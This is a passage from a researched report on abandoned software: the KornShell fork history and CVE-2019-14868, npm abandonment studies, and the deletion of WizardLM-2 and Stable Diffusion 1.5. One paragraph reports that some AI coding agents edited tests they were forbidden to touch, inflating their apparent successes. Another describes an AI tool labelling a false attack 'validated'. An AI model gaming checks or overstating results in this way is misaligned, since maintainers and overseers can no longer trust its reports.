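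In October 2022, a user called Piscium wrote in the Arch Linux thread opened by Hoare (2020), in *[ksh] v2020 is unmaintIaned and unsupported* that Debian's stable release still used ksh2020. Debian's package had in fact contained the 2012 code for two years, and Piscium was probably misled by its version number, which began with 2020. Piscium also explained that 93u+m restarts its version numbers at 1.0.0, which is lower than 2020, so Debian put it in a new package, `ksh93u+m`, and used the old package to move users to the new one.

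Red Hat's packagers had the opposite problem. Their package of the 2012 code had the version number 20120801, so 2020.0.0 looked older. When they adopted ksh2020, they added an epoch, an extra number that their updater compares before anything else. Their note explaining why is in AlmaLinux, which rebuilds Red Hat's system from source. An abandoned program's forks can have version numbers that don't match the order of their releases, so each distribution has to set up its packages so that the code it wants counts as the newest.

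### CVE-2019-14868

The code that Debian restored in June 2020 had a known security flaw, CVE-2019-14868, and Weeraman patched it in the same update.

When one program starts another, it passes on named text values called environment variables. Some of the variables KornShell uses should contain numbers. One of them, `SHLVL`, counts how many shells are running inside one another, and each new shell adds one to it. The 2012 code treated the text as arithmetic in KornShell's own language, which can include commands, instead of just reading it as a number.

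The developers' tests include this value:

`2#11+x[$(/bin/echo DANGER WILL ROBINSON >&2)0]`

The first part, `2#11`, is the number three in binary. The second part refers to an entry in a list called `x`. To work out which entry, KornShell runs the command between `$(` and `)`. The command here only prints a warning, but an attacker could put any command in its place.

The flaw is of little use to someone who can already run commands. It matters on systems that let people set variables but restrict which commands they can run, and in online services that pass visitors' text to a KornShell script. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-14868* (2019) rates the flaw "Important", with a severity of 7.4 out of 10, and lists no known way to reduce the risk other than installing a fix.

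Marian Rehak of Red Hat opened the bug report, *CVE-2019-14868 ksh* (Rehak, 2019), on 1 October 2019 and credited Stephane Chazelas with the discovery. Chazelas replied in the same thread that Oliver Kiddle, a developer of the rival shell zsh, had found most of the problems.

Rader, whose other changes had angered KornShell's users, wrote the fix on 12 December 2019. While the shell is starting, his code accepts only a plain number or one with a stated base, such as `2#11`, and treats any other text as zero. With the dangerous value above, `SHLVL` therefore becomes 1, and the command never runs.

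About eight weeks later, AT&T set ksh2020 aside, along with Rader's fix. The restored code still had the flaw when Dekker forked it, so he had to port the fix to 93u+m. The critics had good reasons to want 93u+ back, but anyone who took it directly from AT&T at that point also got a security flaw that had already been fixed in ksh2020.

### The same fix, made several times

Packagers who shipped ksh2020 could use Rader's patch almost unchanged, and three distributions did so on 7 February 2020. Gilbert (2020), in *app-shells/ksh*, added it to Gentoo's package eleven minutes after opening the bug report. Schwartz (2020), in *[arch-commits] Commit in ksh/trunk (CVE-2019-14868.patch PKGBUILD)*, added it to Arch Linux's package that evening. Vashisht did the same for Fedora (LinuxSecurity, *Fedora 31*, 2020).

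Distributions with the 2012 code needed a backport. In *Re: ksh / CVE-2019-14868*, May (2020) described the one he made for Debian 9. He copied most of Rader's code, but to suit the older shell he replaced the function that reads numbers with the one the 2012 code uses, removed an argument from a call to another function, and deleted a line that set a variable. He also copied the tests, but Debian's automatic tests did not seem to run them, so he typed five cases by hand. All five, including the dangerous one, gave the right answer.

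Dekker had made his own backport two months earlier. It differs slightly from May's patch, which dropped a check for conversion errors that Dekker kept. Neither man reported a problem from this difference. But several people were separately repairing the same few lines of an abandoned program, and each had to test the repair again. A maintained upstream version of 93u+ would have spared them most of this duplicated work.

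How long users waited depended on which release they ran. Red Hat patched one specialised version of its system on 5 February 2020 and its main releases, 6, 7 and 8, later that month. Customers on extended support for releases 7.2 and 7.3 waited until 7 December, almost a year after Rader wrote the fix. Release 5 was too old for Red Hat to patch. Weeraman's patch for Debian 10, in Launchpad's *ksh 93u+20120801-3.4+deb10u1 source package in Debian* (2020), is dated 12 July. The notice for Debian 9, May (2020), in *[SECURITY] [DLA 2284-1] ksh security update*, followed on 21 July. Freexian, which provides extended support for old Debian releases, also patched Debian 8.

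### FreeBSD and Red Hat take up 93u+m

Most of the bugs that Dekker and his colleagues fixed had no CVE to prompt packagers to update quickly, and distributions adopted those fixes at very different speeds.

FreeBSD's packager returned to the 2012 code two weeks after AT&T did. FreeBSD now offers 93u+m in two packages, so users can choose between tested, numbered releases and the newest code with the latest fixes.

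Red Hat first adopted Dekker's fork in Fedora, its faster-moving distribution. Fedora's packagers began by replacing ksh2020 with the 2012 code. In February 2021 a user suggested in *RFE* (Vazquez Perez, 2021) picking some patches from the fork. Dudka proposed taking the whole fork once a beta was ready, and Fedora adopted that beta in August, less than three months after its release. Dekker's decision to rebuild on AT&T's code may have helped by removing Vashisht's objection, but Dudka had supported the fork before the rebuild.

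Red Hat's business customers get these changes much more slowly. A shell generally keeps the same version throughout a major release, according to a post in *More current ksh?*, a thread on the forum of Rocky Linux, another rebuild of Red Hat's system. Release 8 still had the 2012 code with Red Hat's patches, and release 9 had the first beta of 93u+m. Red Hat's system reached 1.0.10 only in release 10, judging by *Package ksh-3:1.0.10-8.el10.x86_64* (2025) from MSVSphere, yet another rebuild.

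So most of the thousand fixes reach a Red Hat customer when the customer moves to a new major release, which may take years. This delay suits people with old scripts, who get security patches in the meantime and can test a new shell before they switch.

### Arch Linux never switched

Arch Linux had adopted ksh2020 early. Eli Schwartz added its first trial version in June 2019, giving as one reason that KornShell was "Now back in active development", according to Arch Linux's *[arch-commits] Commit in (ksh ksh/repos ksh/trunk ksh/trunk/PKGBUILD)* (2019). That was no longer true when Hoare asked Arch to go back to 93u+ on 4 October 2020.

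Schwartz replied the next day that he saw no clear choice, because the 2012 version, the 93v- beta and ksh2020 all had problems. He thought that simply changing the compiler settings might resolve part of the complaint about ksh2020's speed. He also believed that nobody was maintaining any version of KornShell. He had looked at ksh-community and found no commits, but he did not mention 93u+m, which Dekker had announced four months earlier and was actively repairing. Schwartz was an experienced packager who knew what five other distributions were shipping, so if he could miss the new fork, an ordinary KornShell user had little chance of hearing about it.

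In September 2022 Johnothan King, one of 93u+m's main developers, posted a link to the project in Hoare's thread. Piscium added that Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora were moving to it. On 19 February 2023 a second user, Polk, filed a report with Arch titled *Switch from unmaintained ksh 2020 by Kurtis Rader to a maintained version* (Polk, 2023). Polk recommended 93u+m but also wrongly listed AT&T's own repository as actively maintained. Arch closed the report the next day as a duplicate of Hoare's.

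On 28 February Caleb Maclennan, who by then maintained the package, agreed that 93u+m was probably the project to follow. He had looked into it in about 2021 and seen no clear reason to switch, but had since changed his mind. He did not replace the package, and did not explain the delay in the thread. In November 2023 an automatic process closed Hoare's report as "Moved", because Arch had transferred it to a new system, where it was assigned to Maclennan.

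In late October 2026, six years after Hoare's request, Arch Linux still offered ksh 2020.0.0-3 as "The Original AT&T Korn Shell". Maclennan last built the package in November 2021, according to Arch Linux's *ksh 2020.0.0-3* (2021), and someone marked it out of date on 11 August 2024, shortly after 93u+m 1.0.10 came out. Arch's users have the fix for CVE-2019-14868, which Schwartz added in 2020, but they do not get the later repairs through ordinary updates.

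Switching was still possible years later. Gentoo had also shipped ksh2020, and its developers declared 1.0.10 stable in April 2025, according to Gentoo's *app-shells/ksh*.

Arch users who know about 93u+m can still install it using a build recipe that King maintains in the AUR, a collection of user-contributed packages. But they have to find the recipe and replace the official package themselves. AUR's *ksh93-git* (2017) includes requests to make 93u+m Arch's standard version. The problem extends to systems that take their packages from Arch, such as Artix Linux, which rebuilt the same abandoned version in August 2024, as Artix Linux's *ksh 2020.0.0-3* (2024) shows.

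## Abandoned npm packages: how often it happens and how users respond

Researchers have studied large groups of programs to measure how often an abandoned one finds a new maintainer and how many users act when it doesn't, which a single case like Dekker's rescue of KornShell can't show. The best figures on users come from npm, the main collection of reusable code for JavaScript, the language of most web pages. npm held about a million packages in 2020.

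### How one program comes to depend on another

A programmer who needs code for reading dates, for example, will usually use a package someone else wrote. The program then depends on that package, and the programmer lists it in a file called `package.json`. The npm tool downloads everything on that list. Most packages depend on other packages, so a program can contain code by people the programmer has never heard of.

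Each entry in the list also specifies which versions the program will accept. If the entry is `1.4.2`, the program stays on that version until somebody edits the file. If it is `^1.4.2`, which programmers call a floating version, npm may install any later version below 2.0.0, so a fix can arrive without anyone editing the file.

Maintainers can also warn users through npm by deprecating a release, which marks it as one that people should stop using. Anyone who installs that release then sees the maintainer's message. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2021) studied this mechanism in *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*.

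### How many packages are abandoned

The number of abandoned npm packages depends heavily on how abandonment is defined. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted a package as abandoned if it had no release for 12 months, which gave about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages. According to the study, this is likely an overestimate, because many npm packages are only a few lines long and may be finished.

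Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, looked for packages whose abandonment had a clear date. They counted a package as abandoned if it had an explicit notice, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with none. An explicit notice could be a line saying "no longer maintained" near the top of the project's introduction, or GitHub's archive setting, which closes a repository to changes. Allowing even three changes a year brought in too many packages that someone still maintained.

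This test covered 28,100 widely used packages. Each had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020, and enough recorded activity to make a silence noticeable. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of them in those six years, or 15%. The true share is probably higher, because identifying a silence required two years of evidence on either side, which limited detection to the middle of the period. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the rest, so users could not have avoided them by choosing popular packages.

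### What users did about it

Miller and colleagues then looked for public GitHub projects that listed one of these packages as a dependency when it was abandoned. From a random sample of 60,000 candidates, they estimated that there were about 283,000 such projects. Only about 78,000 showed any later activity. The rest were dormant too, so nobody was likely to repair them, whatever happened to the packages they used.

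Of the 2,288 active projects in the sample, 419 (18%) had removed the abandoned package by September 2023, although every project had more than two and a half years to do so. Those that removed it took 13.5 months on average. Removal includes switching to a fork, so a fork under a new name could have reached at most 18% of these projects in that time.

The same researchers found that projects treat ordinary updates in much the same way, so this doesn't necessarily show indifference to abandonment in particular. They measured responses to both updates and security patches, excluding projects whose floating versions let npm install the new release automatically.

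| Event | Share of active projects that responded | Average delay among those that did |
|---|---|---|
| Package abandoned | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary update | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Security patch | 44% | 8.5 months |

The omitted projects matter a great deal. Floating versions immediately applied 70% of the security patches and 33% of ordinary updates. When a security patch had to be installed manually, more than half of the projects never installed it. Abandonment has no such automatic remedy, because somebody has to choose a replacement and change the program to use it.

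Waiting can also be sensible, since an abandoned package may keep working for years. *Designing Abandabot*, an interview study with 22 maintainers, found that their concern about an abandoned package depended on how deeply it was built into their project, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed, and outside pressures. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) adds that users of the same abandoned package could share the work of replacing it, but often leave it to one another because each has other things to do.

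An explicit notice seems to help. Projects still using an abandoned package removed it at 1.58 times the rate when the maintainer had announced the end of maintenance rather than simply stopped (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98), after adjusting for differences such as project age and size. Some of the gap arises because the researchers dated a silent package's abandonment from its last code change, when users couldn't have known it was the last. Maintainers who leave a notice may also be more likely to recommend a replacement, which the analysis didn't measure. But a notice takes only a few minutes to write, so even a smaller effect would justify one.

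Most projects that responded already kept their other packages up to date and had basic documents such as a licence and a contributor guide. Having more maintainers, or contributors from companies, made no detectable difference.

### How often someone takes over

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known figures for the rescue of abandoned projects. It examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects in six groups of programming languages and estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects.

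In 315 of the projects (16%), all the developers in this core group left. Of those projects, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new developer took on a comparable share of the work. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one newcomer did so. KornShell fits this pattern, since Dekker began alone.

Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without a change, but by their own test that rule would have misjudged 18% of developers, who paused for longer than a year and then came back. They also excluded projects openly labelled as unmaintained, which probably makes survival look more common than it was. Their 16% measures something different from the 15% in the npm study, because a project could lose its whole core group and still receive changes from others.

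Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. Most had done so because they used the software themselves. The developers said the main obstacles were lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the official repository. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes a more severe form of the permission problem, in which volunteers can't publish under the project's name because nobody can access the account that holds the rights.

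Volunteers who can't get access to an abandoned project may fork its code, but they tend to split their work across many forks. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 2,851 forks of 47 unmaintained Python libraries, all created after maintenance stopped. None had replaced the original. Many such libraries are still heavily used. `requests-html`, for example, has had no release since 2019 but still gets more than a million downloads a month.

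### Can AI agents do the missing maintenance?

Lin and colleagues used the same 47 libraries to test AI agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on their own. Each library had worked on the version of Python it was written for but failed its own tests on Python 3.13. The agents received each broken library with no description of the problem and had to make its tests pass again.

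They succeeded with 34 of the 47. The researchers then installed those libraries and used them as a real program would. Seven failed, and another five either had no meaningful repair from the agent or had not needed one. The other 22 worked, but when the researchers searched more closely, they found that the repairs had introduced new faults into five of them and that another five had faults with other causes. That left 12 sound repairs, about a quarter of the 47.

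Some agents also edited the tests, though their instructions forbade it. On a larger set of 193 Python projects, four systems built on Anthropic's Claude Code lost between 38% and 53% of their apparent successes when the researchers undid those edits. GPT-5.2, using OpenAI's Codex tool, lost only 4%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates are best read as a minimum. Agents' changes will probably still need checking, though, and an abandoned library has no maintainer to do it. The experiment also tested whether agents could make projects work with new versions of Python, which is a different task from fixing a security hole.

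AI has so far increased reports of security flaws much faster than fixes. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) count 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. In the disclosure programme they sampled, the usual time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

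Anthropic publishes the largest running count of reported flaws and fixes. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a fix had tripled. Anthropic adds that a published fix may not be widely installed.

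How reports are selected and sent seems to affect whether maintainers fix them. Lbath and colleagues find that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside security firm checked first, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Across other programmes, maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of reports sent in small, carefully selected batches, but only 12% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Bulk reports had low fix rates before AI too. The rate for syzbot, an automated tool, was only 26% between 2019 and 2023. The programmes also differ in the age and seriousness of their reports, so careful selection can't explain the whole difference.

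Maintainers say their work is mainly judging vulnerability reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that less popular projects used to receive about one report a month, while some projects now get hundreds at once, each needing perhaps two to eight hours. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that good reports have mostly replaced the invented ones that plagued him in 2025, but the good ones take longer to assess and rarely include a fix. Once he has confirmed a flaw, he can usually fix it quickly.

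*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes two cases that show why someone who knows the code has to check reports made with AI. In one, an AI security tool reported to the Browser-use project that an attacker might control a certain web address, and labelled the attack "validated". The project replied that the address was fixed in the code. In the other, a person using Claude reported that a check for missing keys was backwards in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but said they were not an expert in the kind of processor involved. A maintainer immediately recognised a copying mistake and promised a fix.

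None of these counts separates out projects without a maintainer. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) comes closest. It examined 94 flaws that had stayed open for a long time and found 16 of them in inactive projects. Most of the long delays therefore happened in projects that still had a maintainer, but in an inactive project nobody is there to read another report.

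The better-measured repair programmes don't fill this gap either. In Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits with OpenAI, an engineer spends a week on a project and writes fixes with AI's help. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the programme's patches, but maintainers have to apply to take part, so abandoned projects can't enter. Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort* argues that people who find flaws in such projects often have a working patch but no useful place to publish it, because most users install finished packages from a registry such as npm and will never see a patch posted on a blog. Chainguard has a commercial interest in supplying the missing packages, though KornShell's packagers faced the same problem in 2020. AI agents can now do some of an absent maintainer's repairs, but nobody has yet measured how many users of abandoned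 software have received them.

### What carries over to AI models

The figure most relevant to downloaded models is the 44% of npm projects that installed a security patch by hand. Those projects were active, had a named fix, and used a system that records what each project depends on. People running downloaded weights may have none of these advantages and usually get no automatic updates, which suggests that a smaller share would install a fix. But an operator who uses a model unmodified may be able to replace it by changing one line, and may want to because the new model is more capable. The npm data can't show which effect is larger.

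The 15% abandonment rate doesn't apply to open-weight models. It depends on a contrast between regular work and silence, but a developer may publish a set of weights once and never intend to revise it, so the model would look abandoned from the day it was released.

Avelino's survival rate is also a poor guide because the newcomers in that study inherited source code, while volunteers who take over an open-weight model usually have little more than the weights. Even the AI repairs of Python libraries depended on old tests of what each library should do, and those tests missed faults in many of the repaired libraries. A model's expected behaviour is much harder to write down, so volunteers would have less to check a repair against.

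## WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5: deleting the official copy

AT&T dealt with ksh2020 by restoring older code at KornShell's official address and posting a notice about the version it had set aside. Some developers of open-weight models have instead deleted the official copy without replacing it. Deletion is their quickest remedy because it requires only access to their own page. A team of Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024. Runway, an AI company in New York, deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that August. In both cases, other people soon offered the same weights on their own pages.

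### WizardLM-2's few hours online

The Microsoft team, which called itself WizardLM, fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models. On 15 April 2024 it announced three new ones in *Introducing WizardLM-2!*, a post on Hugging Face. It published the weights of the largest (8x22B) and the smallest (7B), and promised the middle one (70B) within days. The largest model's card, the description that accompanies the weights, survives in alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. According to the card, the model has 141 billion weights, is based on a model by the French company Mistral AI, and performed only slightly worse than a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the team's own tests.

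The weights disappeared within hours. Under the announcement, one user accused Hugging Face of censorship, and another replied that the decision was probably Microsoft's. The WizardLM team then explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for insulting, threatening or other offensive output required for every new model. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. It promised to finish the test quickly and "re-release our model as soon as possible".

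Several people who had already downloaded the weights re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) adds that the team's Discord channel seemed to contain a link to a list of copies.

The team apparently never re-released WizardLM-2. About three months later it announced a paper on its training methods, but no model. In June 2026 Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, which belongs to the account that posted the promise, listed no public models. The team's other page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team*, has carried ten older models but no WizardLM-2 in any size. The team also didn't give a result for the missing test in its later posts.

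The team has not explained why, and it may not have been free to decide. In the card for an older model, *WizardLM-13B-V1.2*, the WizardLM Team wrote that its organisation had changed its rules on releasing code, data and models. It said it had managed to release the weights but could not publish the training data without authorisation.

### OctoAI's test of a copy

The researchers had withdrawn WizardLM-2 because nobody had tested it, but someone with a copy could still test it. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for paying customers, was already hosting the 8x22B model and continued to do so after the withdrawal. OctoAI asked Vijil, which sells tests of AI systems, to measure the model's toxicity.

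Vijil used 9,900 prompts. Some came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. An AI model built for the purpose generated others, and specialists wrote the rest. Vijil chose the most provocative prompts in each category, collected the model's responses, and had a second model judge whether each was toxic. It ran the same prompts on two Mistral models, the base model that WizardLM-2 started from and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model that Mistral had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed.

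| Test | Prompts | Base Mixtral 8x22B | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 75.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 79.8 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Average of all nine tests | 9,900 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

The table gives Mixtral 8x7B Instruct an overall score of 98.5, the average of its nine results. OctoAI printed 92.93, which made WizardLM-2 look clearly better, though the other two totals match their results. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as clean as an instruction-following model already in wide use. Its lead over the base model is less impressive, since a base model has not been trained to answer people.

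OctoAI wanted customers for the model and Vijil wanted customers for its tests, and their post invites readers to try both. The test checked only for offensive language, so it could not show whether the model would help someone plan a crime. The only sign of weakness was in the adversarial attacks, where WizardLM-2 failed two of 50 prompts and the other models failed none, a difference too small to mean much.

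Even so, the result is the best available evidence on whether WizardLM-2 was unusually harmful, and it suggests that the model was not. Microsoft would have had just as much trouble removing the copies if Vijil had found the model dangerously toxic. OctoAI describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed that a withdrawn model must be toxic, so the deletion may even have spread the copies.

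### Why the copies could stay up

The team had released the 8x22B and 7B models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially. The owner cannot revoke the licence from people who follow its terms. Redistributors must include the licence and keep existing notices, but they don't have to mention that the developer has withdrawn the work. The 70B model was to have a more restrictive licence from Meta, but the team never published it.

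Microsoft could therefore delete its own page but had no obvious copyright claim against other people's copies. If it asked Hugging Face to remove them as a courtesy, the request failed, because people downloaded alpindale's copy 9,808 times in one month in 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal. A developer who grants a free licence can no longer decide when other people stop distributing the work, but such licences also allow volunteers like Dekker to rescue abandoned programs.

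### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway's case involved a known problem with training data. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a LAION database, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other generators, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind it, withdrew the database at once. Eight months later it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION thus replaced what it had withdrawn, as the WizardLM team had promised to do. But cleaning the database did not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images.

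Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in the same week, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) suggests that questions from campaigners prompted the removal. The campaigners, who wrote the article, had been asking the companies involved why the model was still available, and it disappeared within days. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down.

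Nobody was in a good position to repair Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway had created the model with funding from Stability AI, which told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Stability AI worked on later versions, including Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered images. In *Legal issue(s)*, an earlier thread about a takedown request, Hugging Face had flagged the model's official page as having disputed rights and asked both companies to clarify them in public.

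A replacement was on Hugging Face by 7 September 2024, little more than a week after the removal. Its publisher was a one-member account named after the model, not a company. By November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads in a month.

### Broken links

Programs often fetch a model by the address of its page, such as `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`. If the page disappears, a program that has already saved the weights keeps working, but one that needs to download them gets a "404" error, meaning nothing exists at that address.

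Runway's deletion was still confusing users almost a year later. In July 2025 a user wanted to train the model further on new images but could not open the page to accept its licence. The user assumed their account was at fault and asked Hugging Face to reset it (aki0327, *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Someone else explained that Runway's page was gone and pointed to the community copy. Users of other models that relied on Runway's page posted similar warnings, including muhammad-mujtaba-ai in a discussion titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*.

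Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that the WizardLM withdrawal also left 404 errors on GitHub and Hugging Face. By 26 April 2024 the team seemed to have deleted its older models too, according to ethanc8's *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), though the missed toxicity test was a problem only with the new release. Some of the older models returned, and people downloaded WizardLM-13B-V1.2 from the team's page 10,315 times in one month in 2026.

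An error message like this may be the only sign operators get that a developer has withdrawn a model. They see it when they try to download the weights again, but not when they use a saved copy, and it doesn't include the reason for the withdrawal.

### What the copies tell their users

The people who re-upload a deleted model decide what new users learn about it. Alpindale's page repeats the original WizardLM-2 card, including the launch announcement and licence, but does not mention the withdrawal or the missed test. A newcomer could reasonably take WizardLM-2 for a current Microsoft model.

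Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 vary more. The most popular account labels its models "Legacy deprecated", which tells users that they are old but not why Runway removed them. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* says the page mirrors Runway's deprecated original. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy, adds that the model dates from 2022 and is several generations behind. ckpt's *sd15*, apparently another copy, had an empty card despite 33,004 downloads in a month.

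Deletion also made it harder to check whether a copy was genuine. While the official page exists, anyone can compare a file's hash with the developer's. After it is deleted, they need a record of the hash that someone saved beforehand. Ethanc8 listed several copies of the WizardLM models but had not verified any of them and told people to use them with caution. A re-uploader called gobean had downloaded the 7B model on release day and trusted only that set of weights to match the original, but other users had to rely on gobean's account.

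### Downloads and hosting companies

Removing the official copy probably does reduce casual use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in the month before Runway removed it. The main replacement gets 2.36 million a month, about 60% fewer. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the model was ageing and better ones had appeared, and the figure leaves out users who moved to other copies. The deletion may still have put off people who followed an old link, but millions of downloads a month is a lot for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

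A deletion can also signal to hosting companies that they should remove their copies, but few seem to have done so. OctoAI continued to offer WizardLM-2, and Hugging Face hosted the replacements for both models. Civitai, another model hub, still had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives after Runway's removal. It told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse. Runway had weakened the signal by describing the removal as routine housekeeping, and it had expressed no safety concerns that a hub could cite to justify removing the model.

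A ban on one hub also doesn't apply to the others. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Removing the files but keeping the page

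Microsoft handled a later withdrawal differently. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. On 4 September it deleted the larger of the two published models from Hugging Face and took down the code, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a user's backup of the code. The next day Microsoft restored the GitHub page, replacing the code with a statement that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its purpose.

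The statement first said the page would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition Microsoft could hardly meet while other people had copies. The current version of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says only that the company has removed the code.

Copies of VibeVoice survived too, since its MIT licence also permits redistribution. One copy, a user's Hugging Face collection called *vibevoice-models*, has a model card that lists three of Microsoft's protections as built into the weights: a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of requests to detect abuse. The log can't be built in, because logging depends on the software and computer that run the model.

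But Microsoft still had a well-known page, and in December 2025 it used that page to announce a smaller speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime. To reduce the risk of faked recordings, Microsoft supplied the voices in a ready-made format and told users who wanted a different voice to contact the team. The new model won't suit everyone, because it produces only about ten minutes of speech at a time, and someone who wants to imitate a real person will prefer the old one. But well-meaning visitors to the page can learn why the first version was removed and find an alternative.

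Runway deleted a much better-known page, the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. elit333's *Delete v1-5-pruned.ckpt* (2023), one of the changes proposed there, shows that the page had 10,700 likes and 204 discussions and proposed changes by 2024. Runway could have deleted only the weights and left a notice about the training images, with a link to a safer model. People were still trying to open the page in July 2025 and would have seen the notice.

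## Stable Diffusion 2: a successor trained on filtered images

When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, a version with a safety fix had been available for almost two years. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after training it on images filtered to exclude pornography. Most users seem to have stayed with 1.5, even though the release of 2.0 was widely reported and its weights were free.

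### How an image model learns from captioned pictures

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means its developers train it by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having it predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction brings the picture back. A second model, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers that guide the prediction. After training, the image model can start from pure noise and a user's prompt and produce a new picture. A model trained on few pictures of zebras will draw them badly, and a model trained on little pornography will be worse at drawing naked bodies. But the model can also combine things it learned separately. The example prompt on Stable Diffusion 2.0's model card describes an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, which the model can draw without having been trained on such a picture.

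### What changed in version 2.0

The first Stable Diffusion models, released from August 2022, came with a separate program that checked generated images and blocked sexual ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who had downloaded the system could easily switch this program off. Version 2.0 built the protection into the weights, so users could not simply disable it.

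Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users in a chat that the company filtered the training images because an open model trained on both pictures of children and pornography would let people combine the two. Stability AI had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw", as The Verge quoted him in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). "NSFW" ("not safe for work") mostly means sexual images here.

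The training images came from LAION-5B, the same index of web images used for the earlier versions. LAION's classifier estimates how likely each image is to be unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Stability AI set the cutoff at 0.1, which excluded images with even a modest chance of being pornographic. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of the safety of faster image generators, calls even a looser cutoff of 0.2 conservative, although more than 90% of the images in one LAION collection scored below it. That collection was smaller and already filtered, so the share of LAION-5B that passed the 0.1 cutoff may have been quite different.

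Stability AI then trained the model from scratch on 256 specialised processors, according to the *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*. Earlier versions had used OpenAI's CLIP as the text encoder, and OpenAI had not disclosed the images it was trained on. Version 2.0 instead used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. Stability AI credits the new encoder with much better image quality in its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Version 2.0 also offered a larger standard image size. Users therefore had to accept the filter together with these other changes.

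### Complaints, and a looser filter within two weeks

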